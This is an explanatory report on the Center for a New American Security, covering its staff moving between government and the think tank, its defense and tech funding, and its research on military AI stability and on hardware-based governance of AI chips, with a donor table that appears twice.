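# The Center for a New American Security and its work on AI and national security

The table lists the main corporate and government donors from October 2023 to September 2024. Neal Blue, listed under defense, gave through General Atomics, which makes military drones.

| Amount | Defense contractors | Technology and chip companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Northrop Grumman | Amazon, Microsoft | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
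| $250,000–$499,999 | | Google | US European Command |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Neal Blue | Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Meta, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Semiconductor Industry Association | Japan, Taiwan, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a US nuclear laboratory |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Anduril, BAE Systems, Palantir | Intel, Western Digital | |
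| $25,000–$49,999 | GE Aerospace, General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls, L3Harris, Skydio | Apple, Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, Scale AI, SoftBank | Canada, Norway, South Korea, NATO |
| $5,000–$24,999 | Rheinmetall, Textron | | Australia, Finland, Germany |

The technology and chip companies in the table gave at least $2 million or so that year, and the defense contractors at least $1.5 million or so, counting each gift at the bottom of its band. The top band has no ceiling, so the technology companies' lead could be larger, or the defense contractors could have given more. Either way, technology money now matters at least as much to CNAS as the older defense money, though critics usually start with the weapons makers. The technology money comes from firms with a direct stake in AI policy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

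## CNAS, its staff in government and its donors

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on US defense and national security policy. Think tanks are private research organizations whose staff write reports, brief officials and congressional aides, talk to reporters and hold meetings. None of this has the force of law, so a think tank changes policy only when someone in office takes its advice or when one of its own people takes office. On artificial intelligence, CNAS staff have worked mainly on three subjects: the military use of AI and the risk that it starts or worsens a war, ways to control the specialized chips that train and run large AI models, and the dangers that the most capable models pose to national security.

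Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007, when Democrats had been out of the White House for six years. Flournoy had worked on strategy in Bill Clinton's Pentagon. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the center exists to develop national security policy and to prepare the country's future national security leaders. By November 2008 the Wall Street Journal was describing CNAS as a farm team for the incoming Obama administration. Both founders left CNAS to join that administration in 2009, Flournoy as under secretary of defense for policy and Campbell as head of East Asian affairs at the State Department.

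CNAS calls itself bipartisan, and the claim holds up better than this history might suggest. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, used to advise the Republican senator John McCain. Richard Armitage, deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, sat on its board for years. Its alumni who reached Congress include two Republicans, Mike Gallagher and Riley Moore, and two Democrats, Maggie Goodlander and Pat Ryan. Still, the former CNAS chiefs who rose highest after leaving did so under Democratic presidents. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative research group, describes the leadership as former Democratic officials and politicians, which is hard to reconcile with Fontaine's work for McCain. The left-wing magazine In These Times complained in 2019 that CNAS had long pushed Democrats toward war. CNAS is probably best described as a mainstream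 defense institution with more Democrats than Republicans near the top.

CNAS is also fairly small, with 45 to 50 full-time employees by its own count, who work in seven research programs. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, it took in $14.1 million and spent $13.8 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*. Its spending has nearly doubled since fiscal 2015, when it was $7.2 million. Contributions made up 84 percent of its 2024 income. Most of the rest was program service revenue (money earned through its work), which has more than quadrupled since 2022, to $1.9 million.

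### From a task force to a lab

Paul Scharre, now executive vice president, has led much of the AI work. CNAS started an Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative around 2017 and launched a larger project, a task force on AI and national security, on March 15, 2018. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University co-chaired the task force. Scharre, who then directed the Technology and National Security Program (the Technology Program), was its executive director.

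According to the transcript of the launch briefing (CNAS, 2018), Scharre wanted the task force to work out how the United States could stay ahead in AI research and how federal agencies could buy AI and hire people who understood it. The task force would also look at economic disruption, malicious uses such as Russian bots on Twitter and the Islamic State's homemade drones, and how to keep America's own uses safe and lawful. Work compared the stakes to those of the Space Race, said the country should have a national AI agency, and expected the group to take about 18 months.

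Its members were former officials, academics and company executives. One of them, Amir Husain, ran SparkCognition, an AI company that was then working with the Air Force on AI for decision-making. He told reporters at the launch that the United States had to answer Russia's progress with investment of its own. People who build military AI have knowledge that a think tank needs, but they also have something to sell, so Husain brought SparkCognition's interest along with his expertise.

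The task force ran longer than first planned. CNAS (2021) announced in August that Work's new co-chair would be Sarah Sewall, an executive at IQT, the venture investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Martijn Rasser, by then director of the Technology Program, became the task force's executive director. Vivek Chilukuri now directs the Technology Program. The program aims to help the United States and its allies "responsibly win and manage" competition with China over technology, according to CNAS's *Technology & National Security*, so the rivalry is a premise of its research.

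In August 2022, CNAS began an AI safety and stability project that focused on what could go wrong with AI, whereas the task force had mostly focused on how the United States could lead. Scharre called the technology "powerful but brittle" in the announcement by CNAS (2022). Five of the center's programs took part, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risk, funded the project.

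CNAS has since changed "safety" in the project's name to "security". The aims in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* are broad:

- to understand dangerous abilities in advanced models, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the risk that people lose control of an AI system;
- to find ways of governing AI through the computing hardware it needs;
- to improve the US military's own processes for making AI safe and trustworthy;
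- to study how Chinese leaders make decisions about AI and stability;
- to work out how US economic tools should shape the spread of AI.

In November 2023 CNAS also brought academics, industry figures and policy experts together in an AI Governance Forum, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi welcomed (CNAS 2023). By March 2025 more than one CNAS program was working on AI. That month the Defense Program began its own initiative on AI and autonomous systems in warfare, which CNAS (2025) described as a study of how the United States and its allies could use them.

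On November 10, 2026, CNAS opened a separate AI Policy Lab. In a news release, CNAS called the lab "a major expansion of its decade-plus leadership" on AI and national security, and promised deeper research and new expertise. For now, the lab overlaps with the Technology Program, which has kept its own AI staff. Three weeks after the launch, the program's roster still included two AI policy researchers, Caleb Withers and Ben Hayum, along with Daniel Remler, a senior fellow who had just published on China's AI diplomacy.

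### In and out of office

Many Washington think tanks lose staff to each new administration and take in people from the last one. CNAS is unusually open about this. In the political engagement policy it publishes for donors, CNAS encourages staff to advise presidential campaigns in their own time and describes such work as "core to the Center's impact since its inception." CNAS itself stays out of campaigns.

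Flournoy's career is the clearest example. After two years as the first president of CNAS, she ran Pentagon policy from 2009 to 2012, returned as chief executive from 2014 to 2017, and now chairs the board. Campbell was chief executive from 2007 to 2009 and rejoined the board after serving in the State Department. The fiscal 2020 filing on ProPublica lists him as chairman. The next year he coordinated Indo-Pacific policy in Joe Biden's White House, and he later became deputy secretary of state. Work led CNAS in 2013 and 2014, left to become deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-highest post, and was back as a senior counselor by the time the AI task force began. Victoria Nuland, chief executive in 2018 and 2019, was under secretary of state for political affairs from May 2021 to March 2024.

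Former CNAS staff have also held government posts well below the top. Mara Karlin, who was at CNAS in 2009 and 2010, became an assistant secretary of defense. Mira Rapp-Hooper and Rush Doshi, who were there in 2014 and 2015, both went on to senior Asia posts on the National Security Council. Some of these stays were short and came years before the government job, so they are weak grounds for crediting CNAS with the appointments or the policies that followed. But because of these ties, a CNAS author often knows the official who will read the report.

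Much of the movement of AI staff between government and CNAS has been toward CNAS. Scharre came from the Pentagon, and Work said at the 2018 briefing that Scharre had helped write its first policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Remler joined CNAS in December 2025 after three years at the State Department, where Remler led AI policy in the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology and helped write the department's first technology diplomacy strategy (CNAS, 2025). Janet Egan had been a director in the Australian prime minister's department, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report on managing AI risks (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025).

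Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI company Anthropic, is also an adjunct senior fellow in CNAS's Technology Program. Adjuncts hold a title at the think tank but work mainly elsewhere.

The resident AI staff changed a lot in 2026. On a CNAS roster from around autumn 2025, Egan was the program's deputy director and Sam Howell was an associate fellow. James Sanders joined in December 2025 from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. By December 1, 2026, Egan and Sanders had become adjuncts and Howell was no longer on the roster. The roster gives no new employer for any of them. This is a significant loss of experience for a program of this size, regardless of whom the lab recruits.

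In February 2026 the Defense Department announced that it would limit ties with several universities and think tanks, including CNAS. According to InfluenceWatch, from the September term service members could no longer attend specified graduate programs and fellowships at those institutions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the aim was a "more rigorous and relevant education" for military leaders. Officials can still read CNAS reports and hire its staff, but the ban removes one of the usual ways that officers and CNAS researchers get to know each other.

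### Who pays

CNAS publishes a list of its donors each year, sorted by the size of the gift. The table shows the main corporate and government donors from October 2023 to September 2024. Neal Blue, listed under defense, gave through General Atomics, which makes military drones.

| Amount | Defense contractors | Technology and chip companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | Northrop Grumman | Amazon, Microsoft | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
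| $250,000–$499,999 | | Google | US European Command |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Neal Blue | Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Meta, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Semiconductor Industry Association | Japan, Taiwan, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a US nuclear laboratory |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Anduril, BAE Systems, Palantir | Intel, Western Digital | |
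| $25,000–$49,999 | GE Aerospace, General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls, L3Harris, Skydio | Apple, Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, Scale AI, SoftBank | Canada, Norway, South Korea, NATO |
| $5,000–$24,999 | Rheinmetall, Textron | | Australia, Finland, Germany |

If each gift is counted at the bottom of its band, the technology and chip companies in the table gave about $2 million that year, and the defense contractors, which critics usually raise first, gave about $1.5 million. These totals are minimums, and the top band has no upper limit, so the true gap could be wider, or the defense contractors could have given more. Still, technology money has clearly become a large part of the corporate total, and it comes from firms with a direct stake in AI policy, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

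Over a longer period, InfluenceWatch reports $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors, $4.0 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments between 2019 and 2023, figures it takes from a tracker of think tank funding. CNAS's revenue over those five years came to about $69 million. So contractors supplied roughly a tenth of it, and all three groups together about a fifth. If the tracker also counted gifts at the bottom of their bands, which seems likely, the real shares are higher. (The same profile records a $25,000 gift in 2022 from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. CNAS says it returned the money in full.)

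Most of the traceable money for the AI research comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which advises the Good Ventures foundation on its grants. The early grants were small. Open Philanthropy gave $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* lists a grant of $116,744 in October 2020 for Scharre's projects on AI and security. Another $101,187 went to a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to study confidence-building measures for military AI. These are steps, such as a hotline, that make an accidental war less likely without a binding limit on arms.

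Later grants were much larger. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance, a figure it updated in April 2024. InfluenceWatch lists a 2025 grant of $8,324,325 to the AI Security and Stability program twice, once under Good Ventures and once under Coefficient Giving. The amounts are identical, so the two entries are almost certainly the same grant. If it is counted once, the five grants total about $13.7 million.

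The 2025 grant equals 59 percent of everything CNAS took in during fiscal 2024. If it runs for three years, as the previous large one did, it is worth about $2.8 million a year, or a fifth of the center's annual spending. Good Ventures was already the largest recorded funder for 2019 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a database that draws on tax filings. This is hard to see from the donor list, which puts a gift of $500,000 in the same band as one of several million dollars.

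CNAS also receives smaller sums for AI from other donors. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation in New York, gave $505,000 in 2024 for two years of work on competition with China in emerging technologies. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security*, the grant covers research on quantum technology as well as unofficial dialogues with China and Russia on military AI, including a shared glossary of terms.

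### The conflict-of-interest dispute

In 2021 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, accused CNAS of repeatedly breaking its own ethics policy without acknowledging it. Critics worry about overlap between the interests of CNAS's donors and its recommendations, and Taiwan is one example. Taiwan's government gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in the fiscal years before *Rising to the China Challenge*, a 2020 report to Washington. In that report, CNAS researchers urged the United States to put considerable money and senior attention into several goals, including stronger diplomatic and security ties with Taiwan.

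In 2016 the embassy of the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments that restricts exports of missiles and large drones. CNAS later drew on that study for a public paper on US drone export policy.

CNAS answers concerns about donor influence mainly by pointing to its rules. It accepts each gift on the written condition that it keeps full control over anything the money supports, and it says it does not lobby, takes no institutional positions and limits any work with foreign money to genuine research. It publishes its donors' names and generally refuses anonymous gifts, though it makes exceptions for some individuals. Campbell went further when Senator Jim Webb asked him in Congress about possible conflicts, replying that no CNAS publication or public advocacy had ever touched on anything its corporate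 donors worked on. Whether or not that was true then, CNAS could not say it now, because it publishes on AI chips and takes money from Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

The payments are documented in both cases, as is the overlap between the donor's interests and the subject of the research. The claim that the money changed the findings is an inference. The Taiwan case supports it only weakly, since by 2020 closer ties with Taiwan had wide support in both parties, and Taiwan's government could have given to a think tank that already agreed with it. The Emirati case is more troubling because a foreign government paid for private research on rules that limited what it could buy, and public work on the same rules followed. But others also argued against strict limits. At the 2018 briefing, Husain suggested that allies who could not get American Predator drones had bought Chinese ones instead. The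 payment alone cannot show whether the Emirati money changed anyone's conclusions, though drafts or letters from before and after it might.

Money can also matter without changing any of CNAS's findings. Corporate partners get private seminars, issue-specific briefings and access to CNAS experts, and the center tells prospective partners that they "shape strategic policy conversations." Donors also help decide which subjects CNAS assigns staff to. Coefficient Giving made its large grants because it was concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and CNAS now has a multiyear project on those risks. The grants may partly explain why the researchers study this subject, even if they believe everything they write.

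Nvidia gave CNAS at least $100,000 in fiscal 2024, but the donation does not seem to have bought it favorable coverage. CNAS researchers have since written about how to curb the smuggling of AI chips to China, and in autumn 2026 CNAS's *Featured Reports* page included a commentary by Emily Kilcrease and Chilukuri titled *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*.

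## Military AI and international stability

*AI and International Stability* (2021), CNAS's central paper on military AI, examines how AI could push rival militaries into a conflict that both want to avoid, and which confidence-building measures might prevent it. Scharre wrote it with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was also an adjunct at CNAS.

Horowitz and Scharre thought the fear of an "AI arms race" was overblown. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer or the combustion engine than a missile, and in 2021 militaries were spending fairly little on it, so to them this looked like the routine adoption of new technology. They worried instead that each side, afraid the other would field AI first, would cut its testing short, which they called a "race to the bottom" on safety. If they are right, governments can reduce much of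 the danger without capping anyone's arsenal, because it comes from haste and misunderstanding. Their picture of slow adoption now looks dated, however. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the US military had used AI more extensively against Iran than in any previous war.

### How an accident could become a war

Horowitz and Scharre began their argument with the unreliability of machine learning systems, which learn from examples and so tend to work well in conditions that resemble them but can fail badly elsewhere. Militaries have few examples of the events that matter most to them, such as a nuclear attack, and an enemy will deliberately behave in new ways. Horowitz and Scharre contrasted such a system with a soldier who is told to defend a border without starting a war and can work out what that means on the spot. They wrote that even the best AI of 2021 could not do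 this. Today's models follow broad instructions far better, so the worry now is how reliably they would do so in a situation their makers never tested, with an enemy trying to fool them.

The speed of military AI makes mistakes harder to contain. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if neither wants to. Chinese writers call the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". An accidental shooting could then set off a chain of automated responses before anyone stepped in. A drone that has lost its link to base also cannot receive an order to cease fire, much as the armies at New Orleans in 1815 fought because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty.

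When an autonomous ship opens fire, the other government has to guess why. The ship's national leaders may have ordered the attack, a commander may have set the ship up badly, or the software may have failed. Governments already face some of this doubt with human crews, who also make mistakes and exceed their orders, but autonomy adds to it.

Mistakes and doubts are most dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. Early-warning systems have raised false alarms before, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored one that showed an American attack. People tend to trust a computer's output more than they should, which is called automation bias, so a better warning system could make an officer in Petrov's position less likely to question an alarm. Automation bias also matters in conventional war. In the war with Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyze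 data from many sources and recommend possible operations. Horowitz and Scharre had warned that the pressure for speed could affect such decision aids as well as weapons.

All this is reasoning about mechanisms, supported by analogies with fields such as self-driving cars and financial markets. Tom Shugart, an adjunct in CNAS's Defense Program, conceded in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that few major wars have begun with a close encounter between ships or aircraft. He still saw a higher risk between the United States and China, for fairly convincing reasons. A clash would probably happen near China, in waters that Chinese leaders regard as theirs and American leaders regard as international. China has tended to treat military hotlines as a reward for good American behavior, so it may not answer in a crisis. A navy armed with missiles also gains a great deal by firing first.

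### The measures and their costs

Horowitz and Scharre offered their measures as ideas to examine, and they were frank about the drawbacks.

Dialogue is the least demanding measure. Academics from rival countries can meet without committing their governments to anything, which keeps the risk low but also limits the benefit. Some may later take office and bring what they learned with them. Direct talks between militaries could do more, because one side could ask what a particular drone is doing in a contested area, but such talks are hardest to arrange when the two sides trust each other least.

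A code of conduct would set out principles for military AI, probably without legal force. Officials who wanted more caution could cite it when arguing with colleagues. But after agreeing on a vague code, countries might have little will left to negotiate anything more specific, and a dispute over details might lead some to start rival talks, as arguably happened with cyberweapons. A country that held back because of the code would also be vulnerable if others cheated.

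Shared testing standards might also help a rival build better weapons. Governments could publish how they test military AI, agree on what counts as a good test and pool civilian research on safety. A rival that learned to test well would have fewer accidents, but its weapons would also be more effective. Horowitz and Scharre left it to governments to weigh the added safety against the stronger rival. The answer probably depends on whether a government is more worried about an accidental war, which unreliable Chinese drones make more likely, or a deliberate one, in which reliable drones would be more dangerous.

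Their most developed proposal is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. It borrows from the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies.

Suppose two uncrewed patrol ships, one American and one Chinese, meet near a disputed reef. The American programmers have set their ship to hold its course in what they consider international waters, and the Chinese programmers have set theirs to block intruders. With no agreement in place, the ships collide. The Chinese ship's software classifies the impact as an attack, and the ship opens fire. Its link to shore is down, so nobody can call it off. Officials in Washington now have to decide whether Beijing ordered the shooting.

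Under an agreement, both ships would follow the same rules about who gives way, probably an extension of the existing rules for preventing collisions at sea. They would carry lights marking them as autonomous, broadcast their identity and avoid blinding each other's navigation sensors. Each would hold its fire unless the other fired first. If they collided anyway, the two navies could use a hotline to find out what had happened.

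Each navy could check much of this from outside, including, according to Shugart, a ship's position, movement, lights and broadcasts. A rival could not easily verify how the ship would respond to an attack, or even whether a person was steering it by remote control. The rule against shooting first also works only if the software can tell an attack from a collision, and brittle software tends to misjudge unfamiliar collisions.

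An agreement would not stop a navy that wanted a confrontation. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s, more than a decade after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Still, that agreement made collisions and near-collisions between the two navies rarer and less severe, even though neither side could enforce it.

The last group of measures concerns nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers could promise that a human will make every launch decision, and they could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, ships or aircraft. The first promise would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. But a government that fears such an attack and has no automatic response may be quicker to strike first. Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already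 kept humans in charge. The promise would then change little in the short run, and its value would be in holding states to the practice later.

### Five pathways and the problem of testing

In 2023 Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene applied this kind of analysis to a single rivalry. Their report, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), describes five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of war between the United States and China:

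- separate improvements in capability that together give China a military edge;
- effects on decision-making and on the information leaders rely on;
- uncrewed autonomous systems;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
- command, control and communications.

Unlike the others, the first pathway treats a Chinese advantage as a source of instability, and a Chinese analyst could say the same of an American one. The recommendations have a similar tension. Stokes and colleagues want Washington to slow China's military AI, keep its own at the cutting edge and negotiate risk reduction with Beijing. Washington combined such policies during the Cold War, but the first two give China reasons to distrust the third. The report partly allows for this by urging narrow limits on China.

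Testing is easier to improve because the United States can do so on its own. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin of the CNAS Defense Program studied how the Pentagon tests AI. AI systems are hard to test because they depend heavily on their training data and often cannot explain their choices. Wallin also found problems in how the Pentagon buys and checks them. Technical scores may not match how a system performs on a mission, and some products may contain "hidden AI" unknown to users and testers. Principles such as "equitable" do not specify anything testers can measure.

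Based on these findings, Wallin recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Operators should work alongside developers from the start, when designs are easier to change, and officials should turn the Pentagon's principles into measurable targets. The Pentagon should also supply shared simulation tools, so that each program does not have to build its own. Wallin would also loosen some safety policies written for crewed aircraft, which can slow testing of uncrewed aircraft for little gain, since a failed test does not kill a pilot.

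These are sensible proposals, but they depend on commanders being willing to wait for the results. At the report's launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, warned that the rush to field AI before China does could squeeze testing, and that systems would then fail in battle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Horowitz and Scharre had described this race to the bottom four years earlier.

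In a May follow-up (CNAS, 2025), Wallin looked at autonomous systems on the same side. Human crews can improvise when they meet, but drones from different companies can coordinate only if someone has programmed them to.

### The argument for a treaty

Many governments and campaigners want a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. They object that voluntary measures let each military judge its own conduct, and that rules for encounters at sea do not protect people whom a machine selects as targets. They also have wide support among states. Breaking Defense reported that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to five, with the United States in favor, Russia against and China abstaining. China has said it supports a legal instrument, but its definition covers only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch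 off, which excludes almost everything a military would want to build.

Shugart replies that it is too late for a ban, at least at sea and in the air. Israel's Harpy, which can loiter before striking, and an American anti-ship missile probably already meet some definitions of an autonomous weapon. Autonomy is mostly software, so an inspector could hardly tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one unless the drone's hardware could prove what code it was running. Both sides would also jam communications in a war, which would make remotely controlled weapons useless and autonomy hard to give up. Horowitz and Scharre were more open to a treaty. They called arms control for military AI worth exploring and said their measures did not rule it out, though their paper did not cover it.

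Shugart's reply is strong against a complete ban but weaker against a treaty on weapons that target people, since Shugart's reason for expecting less resistance to autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is that most of their targets there would be ships and aircraft. Shugart also doubts that limits would survive a major war. The old rules for attacks on merchant ships did collapse when submarines arrived in the First World War, but voluntary measures would face the same pressure.

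### What governments did

The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The directive allows such weapons but requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many new designs. CNAS is connected to the directive through Scharre, who had led the drafting of the original, and Horowitz, who was running the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the revision came out. Their roles do not make the 2021 paper the directive's source, since the directive governs how the United States approves its own weapons and the paper is mostly about relations between rivals.

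The US political declaration on military AI, also from 2023, is closer to the paper. It is a non-binding statement of principles, and Horowitz and Scharre had suggested that like-minded countries could adopt one if the major powers would not. More than 50 countries joined the declaration, according to Stokes, Scharre and Wallin in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025). But the State Department led the effort, and the Pentagon had adopted its own AI principles in 2020, before the paper appeared. The declaration and the paper may simply both draw on those principles.

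In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a non-binding summit declaration with a similar line (Fortune, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). This fits Horowitz and Scharre's expectation that states would promise to do what they were already doing.

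The promise closely resembles their first nuclear measure, and Campbell, a CNAS founder, was deputy secretary of state when it was made. But the idea was already common. Shanahan had rejected an automated nuclear response in 2019, and France and Britain have made similar statements. The promise also did not include their second measure, on uncrewed launch platforms.

Since then, the Trump administration has taken only part of CNAS's advice. In November 2025, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin urged it to build on the 2023 declaration, lead on global norms and work with Xi to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 promise. At a later summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

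Direct talks with China went further. In May 2026, the CNAS commentary *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* called for measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. In September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The channel looks like the hotline CNAS proposed, although an AI incident need not involve a military.

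Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. His reported remarks did not mention a written text. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The timing fits CNAS's advice, but that is weak evidence that CNAS influenced the agreement.

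The terms are also unclear because Bessent described them in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, that could rule out the automatic missile-defense modes that the US Navy has used for decades. Bessent then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would require almost nothing of either military and would not cover the two patrol ships at the reef.

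## Secure, Governable Chips and the control of AI hardware

The supply chain for the best AI chips runs through the United States and a few partners, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chips are much harder to copy than software, so the US government can influence who builds advanced AI by deciding who may buy them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of AI chips to China, which it tightened a year later and widened again in late 2024. The main worry is that advanced AI could help an adversary with cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass surveillance.

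These export controls cost American companies sales, and smugglers get around them. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed easing both problems by building some of the enforcement into the chips, an approach they called on-chip governance. Fist was an adjunct in the Technology Program. Aarne was a consultant at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which worked with CNAS on the report, according to CNAS's announcement (2024).

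### Why broad controls leak

Once a chip leaves the country, neither its maker nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has it. In a follow-up working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), CNAS researchers and Tao Burga, a fellow at the same institute, traced most of the problems with export controls to this. Because officials cannot separate harmless buyers from dangerous ones, they restrict whole categories of chips and whole countries. That gives foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American parts in their products, which weakens the controls in the long run. The controls also have to keep expanding because chips and algorithms improve. Each year it takes less hardware to build a model with a given dangerous ability, so a fixed limit lets more of those models through.

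Enforcement relies on a blacklist called the Entity List, which exporters check before they sell. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one case from the working paper, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

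Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 across 2024 and 2025, or about 56,000 a quarter. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that favors tighter enforcement, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is at least 33,000 chips. Neither figure is precise, but they are close enough to suggest that smuggling is a large trade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence of diversion, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

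### How a governed chip would work

Aarne and colleagues outlined a design based on a security module, a small, hardened component on every high-performance data center chip. When the chip starts up, the module checks that its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) is genuine and current. If the rules require an operating license, the module also checks that the chip has a valid one. If either check fails, the chip does not run. Because the chip won't run on outdated firmware, users cannot put off security updates, and the manufacturer can fix vulnerabilities after the chip has been sold.

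An operating license is a digital key for one chip. It expires after a set period, and the manufacturer or a regulator then decides whether to issue another. The working paper describes a variant that is used up as the chip performs calculations. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops. A customer would know in advance how much computation each license covers.

The third part, remote attestation, lets a chip's owner prove facts about its use to an outsider, such as how much computation a training run took. The chip does the sensitive work in a trusted execution environment, an area that shields code and data from outside interference, and then produces a signed statement of those facts. The outsider can check the signature and so trust the statement without seeing the model or the data.

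Many of these components already exist. Apple uses similar hardware to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Some companies sell licenses that let them remotely deactivate certain chip features. Aarne and colleagues proposed combining these mechanisms on AI chips and making them strong enough to withstand an owner trying to defeat them.

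Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, and trains a model on them for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. This run is at about a third of that threshold, which the same chips would need about 289 days to reach. With attestation, the company could prove that these chips had performed 3.1 × 10^25 operations without revealing anything else about the model.

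That proof covers only the chips that took part. If the company had 40,000 chips and trained one model on all of them, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold, but the company might present the work as four separate runs. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how many chips the company owned and whether the four groups were working on the same model. Aarne and colleagues recognized part of this problem and said governments would need a way to track who owns data center chips.

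Now suppose the company secretly sells 500 of its chips to a buyer in China, and each has a 30-day license. If the manufacturer learns of the sale, it refuses to renew the licenses, and all 500 chips stop working within 30 days. By then they could have performed at most about 5 × 10^23 operations at the same 40 percent rate, less than 2 percent of the original training run. A shorter license would reduce this further, but honest customers would depend more on the renewal system, and an outage could shut down their data centers.

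However, the manufacturer has to learn of the sale. If the company keeps requesting renewals and passes them on, the license alone does not help much, so it works best alongside a way to check where a chip is.

### Attackers and the timetable

How strong the protection must be depends on who is trying to break it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines three settings that Aarne and colleagues distinguished. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very afraid of being caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend a great deal and do not care who finds out.

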